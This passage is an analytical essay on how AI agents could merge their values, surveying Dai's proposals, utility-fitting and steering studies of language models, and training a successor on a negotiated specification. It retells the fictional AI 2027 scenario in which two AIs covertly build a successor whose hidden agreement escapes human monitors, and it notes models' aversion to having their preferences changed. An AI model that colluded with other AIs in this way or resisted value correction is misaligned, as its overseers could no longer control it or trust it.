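# How AI agents without explicit utility functions could merge their values

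## What it means for two AI agents to merge their values

In a value merger, two AI agents with different goals become one agent, or hand control to one, that pursues an agreed compromise between those goals. The idea grew out of speculation about very capable future systems. In its original form, which draws on decision theory, each agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the merged agent maximises a weighted average of the two functions. Today's AI agents run on trained neural networks, which contain no such rule that an engineer could open and edit, so two of them would have to merge some other way.

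### Utility functions and trained networks

An agent with a utility function assigns a number to each outcome and prefers the option with the highest expected number. If it assigns 10 to one outcome, 4 to another and 0 to a third, it will turn down a guaranteed 4 for an even chance of 10 or 0, because the gamble is worth 5 on average. The numbers have no natural unit, since multiplying them all by a hundred wouldn't change the agent's choices. So before two agents can average their utility functions, they have to agree on a common scale as well as on how much weight each function gets.

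A language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside that calculation, called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each response to each input. The weights determine the policy, though very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same policy. An AI agent is a model that someone has set up to act over many steps, for instance by running code or spending money.

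Developers usually train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it by training it further on new examples or rewards. A reward is a score that a human rater or a program gives to a model's response, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. After training, the developer can delete the scoring program without changing how the model behaves. The reward shaped the model's goals, but it isn't stored inside the model as a goal, and the model may have acquired a slightly different goal that also scored well. Two models therefore can't merge their values by swapping reward functions.

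### Trading, fighting and merging

Agents that want different things from the same resources can fight over them, but the loser may lose everything, and the winner uses up resources it wanted for something else. Trading is usually better, though it has drawbacks too. The comparison between trading and merging goes back to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message on SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. The message begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the costs of getting people to act for the organisation rather than themselves.

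Hidden information and agency costs are both easy to underrate. In the discussion under Dai (2019), *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai later gave the example of a monopolist who would like to charge each buyer a penny less than the product is worth to that buyer, so that every worthwhile sale would go through. But a buyer who knows this will understate the value, so the monopolist sets one price for everybody and some worthwhile sales never happen. The general point of that discussion is that parties with different values often can't rely on each other to tell the truth. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave an example of agency costs in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He said that ancient empires stopped growing largely because a pharaoh had to send a general to conquer new territory, and the general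 might decide that he should be pharaoh.

Dai argued in 2008 that AIs could get the benefits of a merger without having to police private interests afterwards. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests of its own. Each original AI would need to verify only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed function, and Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, whole societies of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one agent was left.

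Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, which should work as well as a merger if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can enforce and verify the deal. The process might then stop when only two blocs are left, since there would be no third party to enforce and verify an agreement between them.

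Two months later Dai found a problem with the averaging itself. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and a war could leave both with nothing, so they have a reason to make a deal. But an agent that maximises the sum of their utilities will put everything into whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the worse chance can predict this and will refuse the deal. It would accept something like a fair coin toss, but a standard utility maximiser has no reason to toss a coin when one goal is more likely to succeed.

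Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs face a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 units to each AI, and the dollar would bring 2 units if spent elsewhere. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, and the guesses differ. Acting alone, each would try its guess and expect 2.7 units. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, expects only 1.35 units from trying one, and so spends the dollar elsewhere. Both original AIs therefore expect to do better by staying separate.

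These cases show that even when agents have explicit utility functions, merging their values takes more than adding the functions together. The two sides need a merged agent that each would accept in place of its own independence. The weighted average describes such an agent well in many situations, but poorly in some.

### The objection that AIs will have no explicit utility function

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people should try to preserve today's legal institutions, since robots that use law to keep the peace among themselves might respect human property under the same law. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so the effort would probably be futile. Dai also warned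 that some safety measures, such as keeping an AI open to human correction, could make it harder for that AI to merge with others.

In the comments, one reader objected that even an AI that behaves as if it were maximising something may have its utility function encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Another commenter called explicit utility functions the biggest weakness in the argument, and expected cooperation to get easier gradually, without a sharp break from past trends. Dai had expected the objection and replied that merging utility functions was only an example, and that AIs might manage by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their values.

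The objection has grown stronger as language models have become the dominant kind of AI. Decision theory doesn't support the premise either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem applies to an agent that already has a complete and consistent ordering of outcomes. The essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that the theorem gives no reason to assume that an AI will have a utility function over states of the world.

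In February 2023, a LessWrong user argued in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge utility functions is not much better than saying humans could. Adele Lopez replied that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the gains from coordination and find a way past the obstacles, which may be true but doesn't identify a way. Dai replied that an AI that improves itself repeatedly is likely to end up with a utility function or some other stable representation of its values, because this would protect it against drift and manipulation. AIs without one could still "negotiate and jointly build successors with values that represent a compromise". Dai thought this would be much easier for them and take fewer resources than the nearest human equivalent, which is perhaps having and raising children together.

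The joint-successor answer is the better of the two for thinking about present systems, because it doesn't require AIs to become a different kind of agent first. It survives the objection because the successor only needs to have compromise values, however they are represented. But the answer is still a conjecture from a forum reply. Dai offered no procedure for building the successor, and the comparison with raising children is not wholly reassuring, because children often turn out differently than their parents expect.

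Machine learning suggests several ways to merge the values of two models, called the parents here. The parents could negotiate a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave and what it should value, and have a successor trained on it until the successor's weights encode the compromise. They could also delegate to a shared agent, a model that serves both of them through instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A third option is output combination, which keeps both parents running and draws each response from a mixture of their probabilities. The crudest option is weight averaging, which creates a new network where each weight is a weighted average of the parents' corresponding weights.

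### What does not count as a value merger

Two agents that trade remain separate and keep their own goals. Each gives something up only to get something in return, and agents with narrow goals may have little to exchange. Millidge notes that an AI obsessed with paper clips and another obsessed with staplers have far less room for trade than humans, who want many things at different times.

A treaty also leaves the agents' goals unchanged, but adds rules. In the fictional scenario discussed in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a ruling AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty that bars one AI, Agent-4, from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another, Deep-2, from using more than 50%. Agent-4 keeps its original goals and would presumably take more if enforcement lapsed. A merged agent has no such limits to enforce. It can also use each resource wherever it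 best serves the agreed compromise, while the parties to a partition would have to negotiate a swap.

Similar training can give two agents similar goals, which can also look like a merger from outside, but agents that agreed from the start have made no compromise. Dai remarks that copies of a single AI would have the same or nearly the same values, and could simply ask one another for honest information. However, a common origin doesn't guarantee agreement. Two copies of a purchasing agent, each trained to get the best deal for its own client, have identical weights, but their aims conflict whenever their clients want the same thing. In the 2023 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do if they decided they should be in charge. The reply was that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial.

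"Model merging" is the related term most easily confused with merging values. Engineers use it for combining the weights of several trained networks into one network, most simply by averaging them, usually in the hope of getting the skills of all the networks without having to run each one. The merged network might pursue a compromise between the original networks' goals, but the shared word "merging" is no evidence that it does. Millidge moves quickly between the two senses, listing shared utility functions and merged weights together as ways AIs could dissolve the boundaries between them.

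### A case with four options

Suppose agents A and B must jointly choose one of four options and have already agreed on a common scale for their utilities.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A's favourite is option 1 and B's is option 2, and each one's favourite is the other's worst outcome. With equal shares, a merged agent should take option 4, which is neither parent's favourite but gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Tossing a coin between options 1 and 2 would give each parent an expected value of 0, no better than option 3.

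How A and B arrive at their shares is a separate bargaining problem, so the shares are taken as given here. They don't have to be equal for option 4 to be best. If A's share is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*, the first two options are worth 2*w* − 1 and 1 − 2*w*, while option 4 is still worth 0.5, so option 4 is best for any *w* between a quarter and three quarters. The case is deliberately easy, with no disagreement about facts and none of the all-or-nothing structure of the paperclips and staples, so a method of merging that misses option 4 has failed at something basic.

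Finding that kind of compromise is the first test for any method of merging values. The merged agent has to notice an option that neither parent would have picked alone, and pick it because both parents value it fairly highly.

The merged agent should also apply the compromise to new situations. Its two parents can negotiate over a few hundred examples, perhaps a few thousand, but it will then face choices they never discussed. An agent that has only memorised "take option 4" won't know how to choose when a fifth option appears that is worth 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B.

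The compromise must also survive further training and attempts by either parent, or by outsiders, to pull the agent to one side. Millidge argues that an AI has no reason to send a probe to a distant galaxy if it expects the probe's values to diverge from its own. Parents likewise have no reason to merge if they expect their successor's values to drift.

Both sides must also be able to check the result. Dai's case for merging over trading depended on this, because the advantage of merging was that the parents could verify the new agent once and never have to monitor it again. With an explicit utility function, verification means confirming that the new agent runs on the agreed formula. A trained network has no such formula, and the user who asked the 2023 question compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. A coin-tossing agent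 would be simple to check and would last indefinitely, but it would miss option 4. A trained successor might find option 4 every time and still leave both parents unsure why. The parents would need to settle such doubts before transferring their assets, because afterward they would have nothing left to bargain with.

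## Whether a language model has a utility function that can be read off

Dai's original recipe for a merger would still work if someone could read a utility function off each parent. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to do roughly that with language models, mostly to find out whether the models have picked up values that their developers never intended. But the statement that a model "has a utility function" can mean at least four things, and people often quote evidence for one of them as if it supported the others:

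- The model stores a utility function. Somewhere in its weights there is a rule that gives outcomes numbers, and the model consults that rule when it chooses.
- A utility function fits the model's choices. An observer can give outcomes numbers that predict what the model will pick.
- Some part of the network encodes the model's goals, and an engineer could separate that part from the rest.
- The model's goals drive what it does outside the test that measured them.

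Economists fit utility functions to shoppers' choices without assuming that shoppers' brains store those functions. Likewise, a utility function that fits a language model's choices well may not be stored in the model. A good fit also doesn't show that the preferences affect what the model does in other settings. Someone who consistently ranks opera above football when asked might never buy a ticket to either. And goals could drive everything a model does while being spread so widely through the network that nobody could isolate them.

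### Turning choices into numbers

The usual method is to make a model choose between two outcomes many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Then they swapped the order and asked again, since the order can affect the answer.

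Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers recorded how often the language model picked each outcome and fitted a Thurstonian model to those frequencies. This is a statistical model that treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). Whichever outcome gets the higher draw wins the comparison, so the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

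P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *z*. Two outcomes with equal means give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches certainty as the gap between the means grows.

Suppose a language model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over a parrot 69% of the time. For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the horse's utility must be one unit above the kayak's, and the kayak's half a unit above the parrot's. That puts the horse 1.5 units above the parrot, so the model should pick the horse over the parrot about 93% of the time. If it usually picks the parrot instead, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities can fit all three comparisons. Researchers test a fit by holding back some of the pairs and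 checking its predictions against them.

### How well the numbers fit

Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models and found that utility functions fit the larger models better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to satisfying expected utility theory, which requires the utility of a gamble to equal the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions with no list of options, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

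Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life had about the same fitted value as ten American lives, though the model's answers may contradict this preference if someone asks about it directly.

These choices were between imaginary outcomes and had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions drawn from Quora. The trend was less certain on samples of professional work. After the researchers excluded models with a strong habit of choosing whichever option came in a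 certain position, the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to tell from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of the model, but a habit of choosing options by their position is not a value that a merger should preserve.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closest to saying that a utility function is already there to be read. A language model calculates its probabilities for the next piece of text from scores called logits:

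P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the logit for the piece of text *i*, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but they can record the logits directly if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

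The equivalence holds for any network that chooses its words by this formula, even one with circular preferences, so it doesn't show that a network's preferences are consistent. The logits depend on the whole prompt, so the network computes new scores for the letters "A" and "B" each time, and an investment listed as A could get a different score if it were listed as B. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test for stability separately.

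One study gave 12 models menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. All were risk averse, though to different degrees. They almost never chose an investment that was worse in every respect, and their rankings contained almost no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but their strength changed with the menu. Moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its score. So could adding a third investment that was strictly worse than one of the first two, which should have made no difference.

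The wording of a question can also change which option a model chooses. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in research for the Federal Reserve, found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money between two parties. When the researchers reworded the task to hide its social context, the models' choices shifted toward larger payoffs.

A utility function fits many models' choices, at least within one format of question, and the fit has generally improved as models have become more capable. But a model could produce all of these results without using a stored utility function to make its choices.

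### Whether the preferences affect anything else

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same preferences in ordinary work. For each of seven models, they fitted utilities to the model's choices among religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Except for the policies, the options were numbers of lives saved, so a model might compare saving 60 giant pandas with saving some number of another animal. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

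The same models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the promised outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promises. If the rankings worked as incentives, the entries written for highly ranked outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties.

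They won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
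| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays about 17 words longer on average and failure reports about 66 words longer. A separate language model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper. Changing the promised outcome altered those lengths by less than two words.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked several alternative explanations. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The models also had room to improve, since asking them for more effort had produced better entries than the ordinary ones, while entries for highly ranked outcomes were no better than ordinary. A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman's account of the work, suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman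 replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' work in the same competition, and that they seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

That reply is convincing about the competition format, but it doesn't explain why harm mattered and preference did not. Training teaches models to hold back on harmful requests, so the harm result may be a trained reaction to certain words. The null result also has a small exception at the largest utility gaps, where the highly ranked side won more often. This was entirely because of the political policies, and Ackerman thinks the models were writing worse for policies they ranked very low. The researchers couldn't afford to test the strongest models of the time.

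Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate models in the way that equivalent preferences motivate animals, and that worrying preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. But effort may be the wrong thing to measure for a merger, because the parent agents care mainly about how the merged agent would use the resources they hand over. A civil servant with strong opinions about policy can write every memo equally well, but might spend the budget very differently from a colleague if put in charge of it.

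The evidence on that kind of decision is more favourable to the fitted preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked the models in separate conversations where a user should donate. The rank correlation between preferences and advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. But asking a model to choose between two charities is very close to asking which one it prefers, so a strong correlation was likely.

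The relationship was weaker in tasks less like that question. When a correct answer on a reading test would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no reliable difference. The effect was under one percentage point in the model that Slama and colleagues give as an example. They found no effect on longer tasks with software tools, though the trial was too small to detect a slight one. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences whenever someone asks for help.

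Unlike Zhou and Ackerman, Wang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models have something like the private preferences of individual people. The two experiments are compatible because Wang and colleagues let models choose their work, while Zhou and Ackerman fixed the work and changed the reward. A model can have a stable tendency to pick metaphors over temperature conversions and still not work harder to help giant pandas.

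Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied models in situations closer to that of an agent with partners and rivals. The models played three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's, such as deciding how much to take from a shared resource. From the moves, the researchers estimated how much each model cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated habits such as planning only one step ahead and repeating the last move, so that they would not mistake poor planning for selfishness. Preferences measured with 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. Parents who wanted to know each other's values would apparently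 learn more from watching each other play than from asking a list of questions.

Asking a parent to describe its own values may be even worse. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models decide whether patients were ill, with the option of deferring the decision. The right choice depends on how likely the illness is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed illness as a loss of 5, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.8 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 1. Someone who saw only the diagnosis couldn't tell whether the model had assigned a large loss to missed illnesses or a high probability to this one. So the researchers also asked each model for its probability, then worked out which losses best explained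 its decisions.

The costs that the models reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and the wording of the question, while the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because they came from the same decisions they were then used to explain, but for three of the four models the difference is large. A bigger problem is that the fitted costs changed when the prompt included an explicit probability. The models then deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction.

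A parent could therefore misstate its own priorities in a negotiation without intending to deceive. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that models' descriptions of themselves could predict what they did later in the same conversation, but often failed to predict what they did in a separate one.

### Looking for goals inside the network

All of this evidence comes from a model's outputs, but researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains to predict something, such as the utility of the outcome in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, such probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about utility is therefore present in the network, but a probe can't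 show whether the network uses it.

To find out, researchers change the activations and see how the model's behavior changes, a technique called steering. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which they call a preference vector. In one of the models, Google's Gemma-3-27B, they added the vector to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other. This controlled which task the model chose, and worked about as well when one task was harmful as when both were benign. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

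This is the best evidence so far that a model's preferences have a location. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, had found only a weak effect from steering. But two results should worry anyone hoping to extract the preferences and put them elsewhere. First, steering a single benign task down could settle the choice completely, while steering one up helped only a little. We would not expect this asymmetry if steering simply raised or lowered a task's utility. Second, the best layer for changing the preference was not the best layer for reading it. Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, with a peak at layer 23, whereas the probes' predictions carried over best to new conditions at layer 32.

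When a model is told to adopt a persona with different tastes, the same vector also tracks the persona's tastes. This makes the vector good for measuring preferences but a poor candidate for a permanent store of the model's own values. Two parents would first have to agree on which prompt brings out the values they want to merge.

Other work finds directions for traits and priorities rather than preferences between tasks. *Persona vectors* (2025) takes a trait described in ordinary language, such as "evil", and automatically finds a pattern of activity that controls it. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) reads and steers a model's internal priorities when values conflict. The paper cautions that its experiments don't establish a universal ordering of values and that steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

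Developers can change a model's goal by retraining the model, without first finding where the goal is. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model toward chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues moved a model's preferences toward those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Both results are encouraging for a merger through training, but neither team identified a part of the network that someone could remove and install in another one.

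### Dai's proposal to isolate the values and average them

Dai's answer to the objection about neural networks, in the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, was that AIs could isolate the value-encoding parts of their networks. They could then optimise a weighted average of what those parts put out. For any outcome *o*, parent A's part would return a number *v*A(*o*) and parent B's part would return *v*B(*o*). The merged agent would look for the outcome with the highest value of

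*w* · *v*A(*o*) + (1 − *w*) · *v*B(*o*)

where *w* is A's share. Dai added that the AIs would probably need to look inside the two parts to settle the shares, and couldn't just treat them as black boxes.

If the parts existed, the merged agent would find option 4 in the earlier four-option case and could judge a fifth option without further negotiation.

The preference vector, however, is a list of coefficients that is meaningless without the layers that turn a task description into activations. Those layers also hold the model's knowledge of language and the world. Computing *v*A(*o*) would therefore require keeping most of parent A, running it on a description of the outcome, and reading the result from a middle layer. This would work even though two networks usually represent the same idea with different activations, because each parent would take ordinary text as input. But it would mean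 keeping both parents as judges, and using their scores to train a successor is a different route to a merger.

Keeping the parents as judges doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that the probes may be wrong about unusual plans. Researchers have trained and tested them on ordinary tasks and outcomes, but a merged agent would search a great many possible plans for the one with the highest combined score, and such a search tends to find cases where the score is wrong. A linear probe that is right about 95% of everyday comparisons could still give an enormous score to a bizarre plan that neither parent would have chosen. The steering experiments don't address this, because they change choices between two given tasks and don't use the vector to guide an open-ended search.

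Dai had a fallback argument in case values turn out to be too entangled with everything else. Dai saw no clear reason why there couldn't be other AIs that were nearly as intelligent and had cleanly separable utility functions. Those AIs could merge, coordinate better, and outcompete those that couldn't merge.

Selection could work like this only if separable AIs gain more by merging than they lose from their design, and only if rivals can't get the same advantage another way. The experiments with preference vectors slightly support the first condition, since a usable direction appeared in a model that nobody had designed to have one. The second condition looks doubtful. If entangled AIs can negotiate a compromise and train a successor on it, as Dai later proposed, they get much of the same benefit and keep their design. Separability is also risky, because a goal that is easy for a partner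 to read and copy may be easy for an enemy to edit.

There may also be less to gain from merging. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' fitted utilities became more alike as the models grew, probably because developers train them on overlapping data. Parent AIs that already agree on most things have less reason to adopt a special design. For now, developers choose the designs, and they do so for other reasons. The argument concerns what competition might eventually produce among AIs that design their own successors, so it can't help two existing language models whose values are entangled.

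### What fitted utilities could do for two parents

Parents with fitted utilities over the same list of outcomes could see roughly where they agree. They could look for outcomes that both rank near the top, such as option 4, and focus their bargaining on the pairs of outcomes where their preferences differ most. They wouldn't need access to each other's weights, since the method requires only answers to questions. They could also add versions of the merger itself to the list and compare them with staying separate. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they asked models about futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were increasingly averse to such futures, particularly when the preference was strong, although the researchers saw no sign that present models actively resist changes to their values.

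Adding the two sets of numbers is much riskier than comparing the rankings, because a Thurstonian fit measures every gap relative to the randomness of that model's own answers. Suppose A picks its favourite over its second choice 98% of the time and B does so 69% of the time. With the variances set as before, A's gap is 2 units and B's is 0.5, so A's preference would count four times as much in a simple sum. But B may care just as much and be more sensitive to how the question is worded. We can't tell from the fitted numbers, so they don't provide the common scale that an average needs.

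The instability that Buchanan and Foster found also matters here, because a weighted average depends on how strong the preferences are. In the four-option case, A ranks the options 1, 4, 3, 2 and B ranks them 2, 4, 3, 1. If the rankings stay the same but option 4 is worth only 0.1 to each agent, and each agent's worst option is worth −0.2 instead of −1, then options 1 and 2 each average 0.4 and option 4 averages 0.1. The merged agent would then drop the compromise and give one parent its favourite. Changes in wording that leave both rankings intact could therefore decide whether the merged agent chooses a compromise.

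A list of outcomes also leaves out most of a model's policy, such as how much risk to take with someone else's money, when to stop and ask for permission, and whether to tell a user something unwelcome. Further lists can cover some of these choices, as the studies of investments and diagnoses show, but the choices depend on the setting, and the parents can't list every setting in advance. A merged agent could therefore reproduce both parents' rankings of all 500 outcomes and still handle ordinary tasks in a way that neither parent would accept.

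## Training one successor on a negotiated specification

A written specification can cover the conduct that a ranked list of outcomes leaves out. Two parent agents could agree on a text and train a successor until it follows the text without having it in its prompt. This route to a merger is the closest to what AI developers already do. The main difference is that a developer can decide the final text alone.

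### From a negotiation to a trained model

Suppose agent A manages a warehouse business, and its training has made it value speed and low costs. Agent B manages a rival business and cares more about avoiding losses. They are ruining each other with price cuts, so they decide to build one successor to run both businesses.

A and B each begin by stating what they want. They would do better to also exchange records of their past decisions, because models often misreport the priorities behind their own decisions, as the experiment with medical diagnoses showed.

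They then bargain over a text. Some clauses concern outcomes, such as how much profit to reinvest, and others concern conduct, such as when to consult the owners. Software could help with the drafting. In *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents proposed, edited and deleted written rules, keeping only the changes that improved results on labelled examples. Those rules stayed in the prompt rather than being trained into the model.

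Next, A and B turn the specification into training material. They give a model the specification and an imaginary situation, such as a late delivery, and ask for a response that follows the specification. Then they train the successor on the situation and response without the specification, so that it learns to act as it would if it had been shown the specification. They can also have the successor write several responses to a new situation, have a grader score each one against the specification, and use the scores as rewards.

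Before handing anything over, A and B test the successor on situations they left out of training. Each parent would want to choose some of these itself and keep them secret until training ends. If both are satisfied, they transfer their accounts, contracts and data to the successor and stop acting on their own.

Instead of training a new model, A and B could each be fine-tuned on the same text. This takes less compute, and neither has to give up its assets. But the two agents would start from different weights and may keep some of their old habits, and each would need to verify that the other's training worked. Dai's 2008 proposal that all the minds adopt the same combined utility function had the same weakness, since it relied on someone to enforce and verify the deal. A and B could also fine-tune a copy of A as the successor, but B would have good reason to object, because the copy would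 probably do what A would have done wherever the text left a choice open.

### Consensus-1, the fictional example

The best-known account of a jointly designed successor is fictional. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China each come to depend on a superintelligent AI. By 2029 both countries have built enormous arsenals, and as a way out, the two AIs propose to design a successor together, called Consensus-1, that would replace them both. Its goal would be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, the Americans replace the old model on all of their chips, and the Chinese do much the same.

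The deal is a real compromise between the two AIs' goals, but those are not the goals their developers tried to train. Consensus-1 inherits those goals and has no rival. It waits until humans have stopped worrying, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of them. This original Consensus-1 is a merged agent, unlike the treaty enforcer of the same name in the scenario discussed earlier.

The story contains two agreements, a public one about human flourishing and a private one that determined what the successor would actually pursue. Human monitors could watch engineers install the new model without learning which agreement it embodied. Two parent agents could face the same problem if one of them ran the training, because that agent might base the examples and grades on a different specification from the one they negotiated.

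The story gives little evidence about whether such a merger could work, because it doesn't show how the AIs settled their differences or how each made sure that its own goals survived. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they left out the details of what the Chinese AI got because it didn't seem important, but getting those terms would have been the Chinese AI's whole reason for negotiating.

An earlier chapter is more cautious. In it, a fictional company trains a model on its specification, and its safety team wonders whether the resulting honesty is deep or will fall apart in some new situation. Real developers share this worry and have published some evidence on it.

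### How developers train on written texts

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Its researchers had a model criticise and compare responses using a short list of written principles, rather than relying on human raters for every judgment. Such lists have since grown into long documents, which developers use at several stages of training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. The company treats it as the final authority on these, and says that other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly to generate training data and rank responses. Several Claude models contributed to it, so AI models already help write the text used to train later models, although Anthropic decides what goes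 in.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is written mainly for people rather than models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. Short examples show a response that complies and one that doesn't, often for a borderline request. When instructions conflict, a chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

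A and B could borrow the hard rules, defaults and examples for their negotiated specification, but the chain of command would be less useful because it settles conflicts by ranking whose instructions matter more. A and B are equals, or nearly so, and their specification has to cover how to weigh one's interests against the other's in the same decision. Neither company's document was designed for that, so the experience of training on those documents is only partly relevant.

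OpenAI's experience of drafting a specification is more encouraging. Dozens of its employees have contributed text, and OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible once people write down a tradeoff precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. But these employees share an employer and a deadline, and none of them would lose a business if the final wording was something they opposed.

### How far the training carries over

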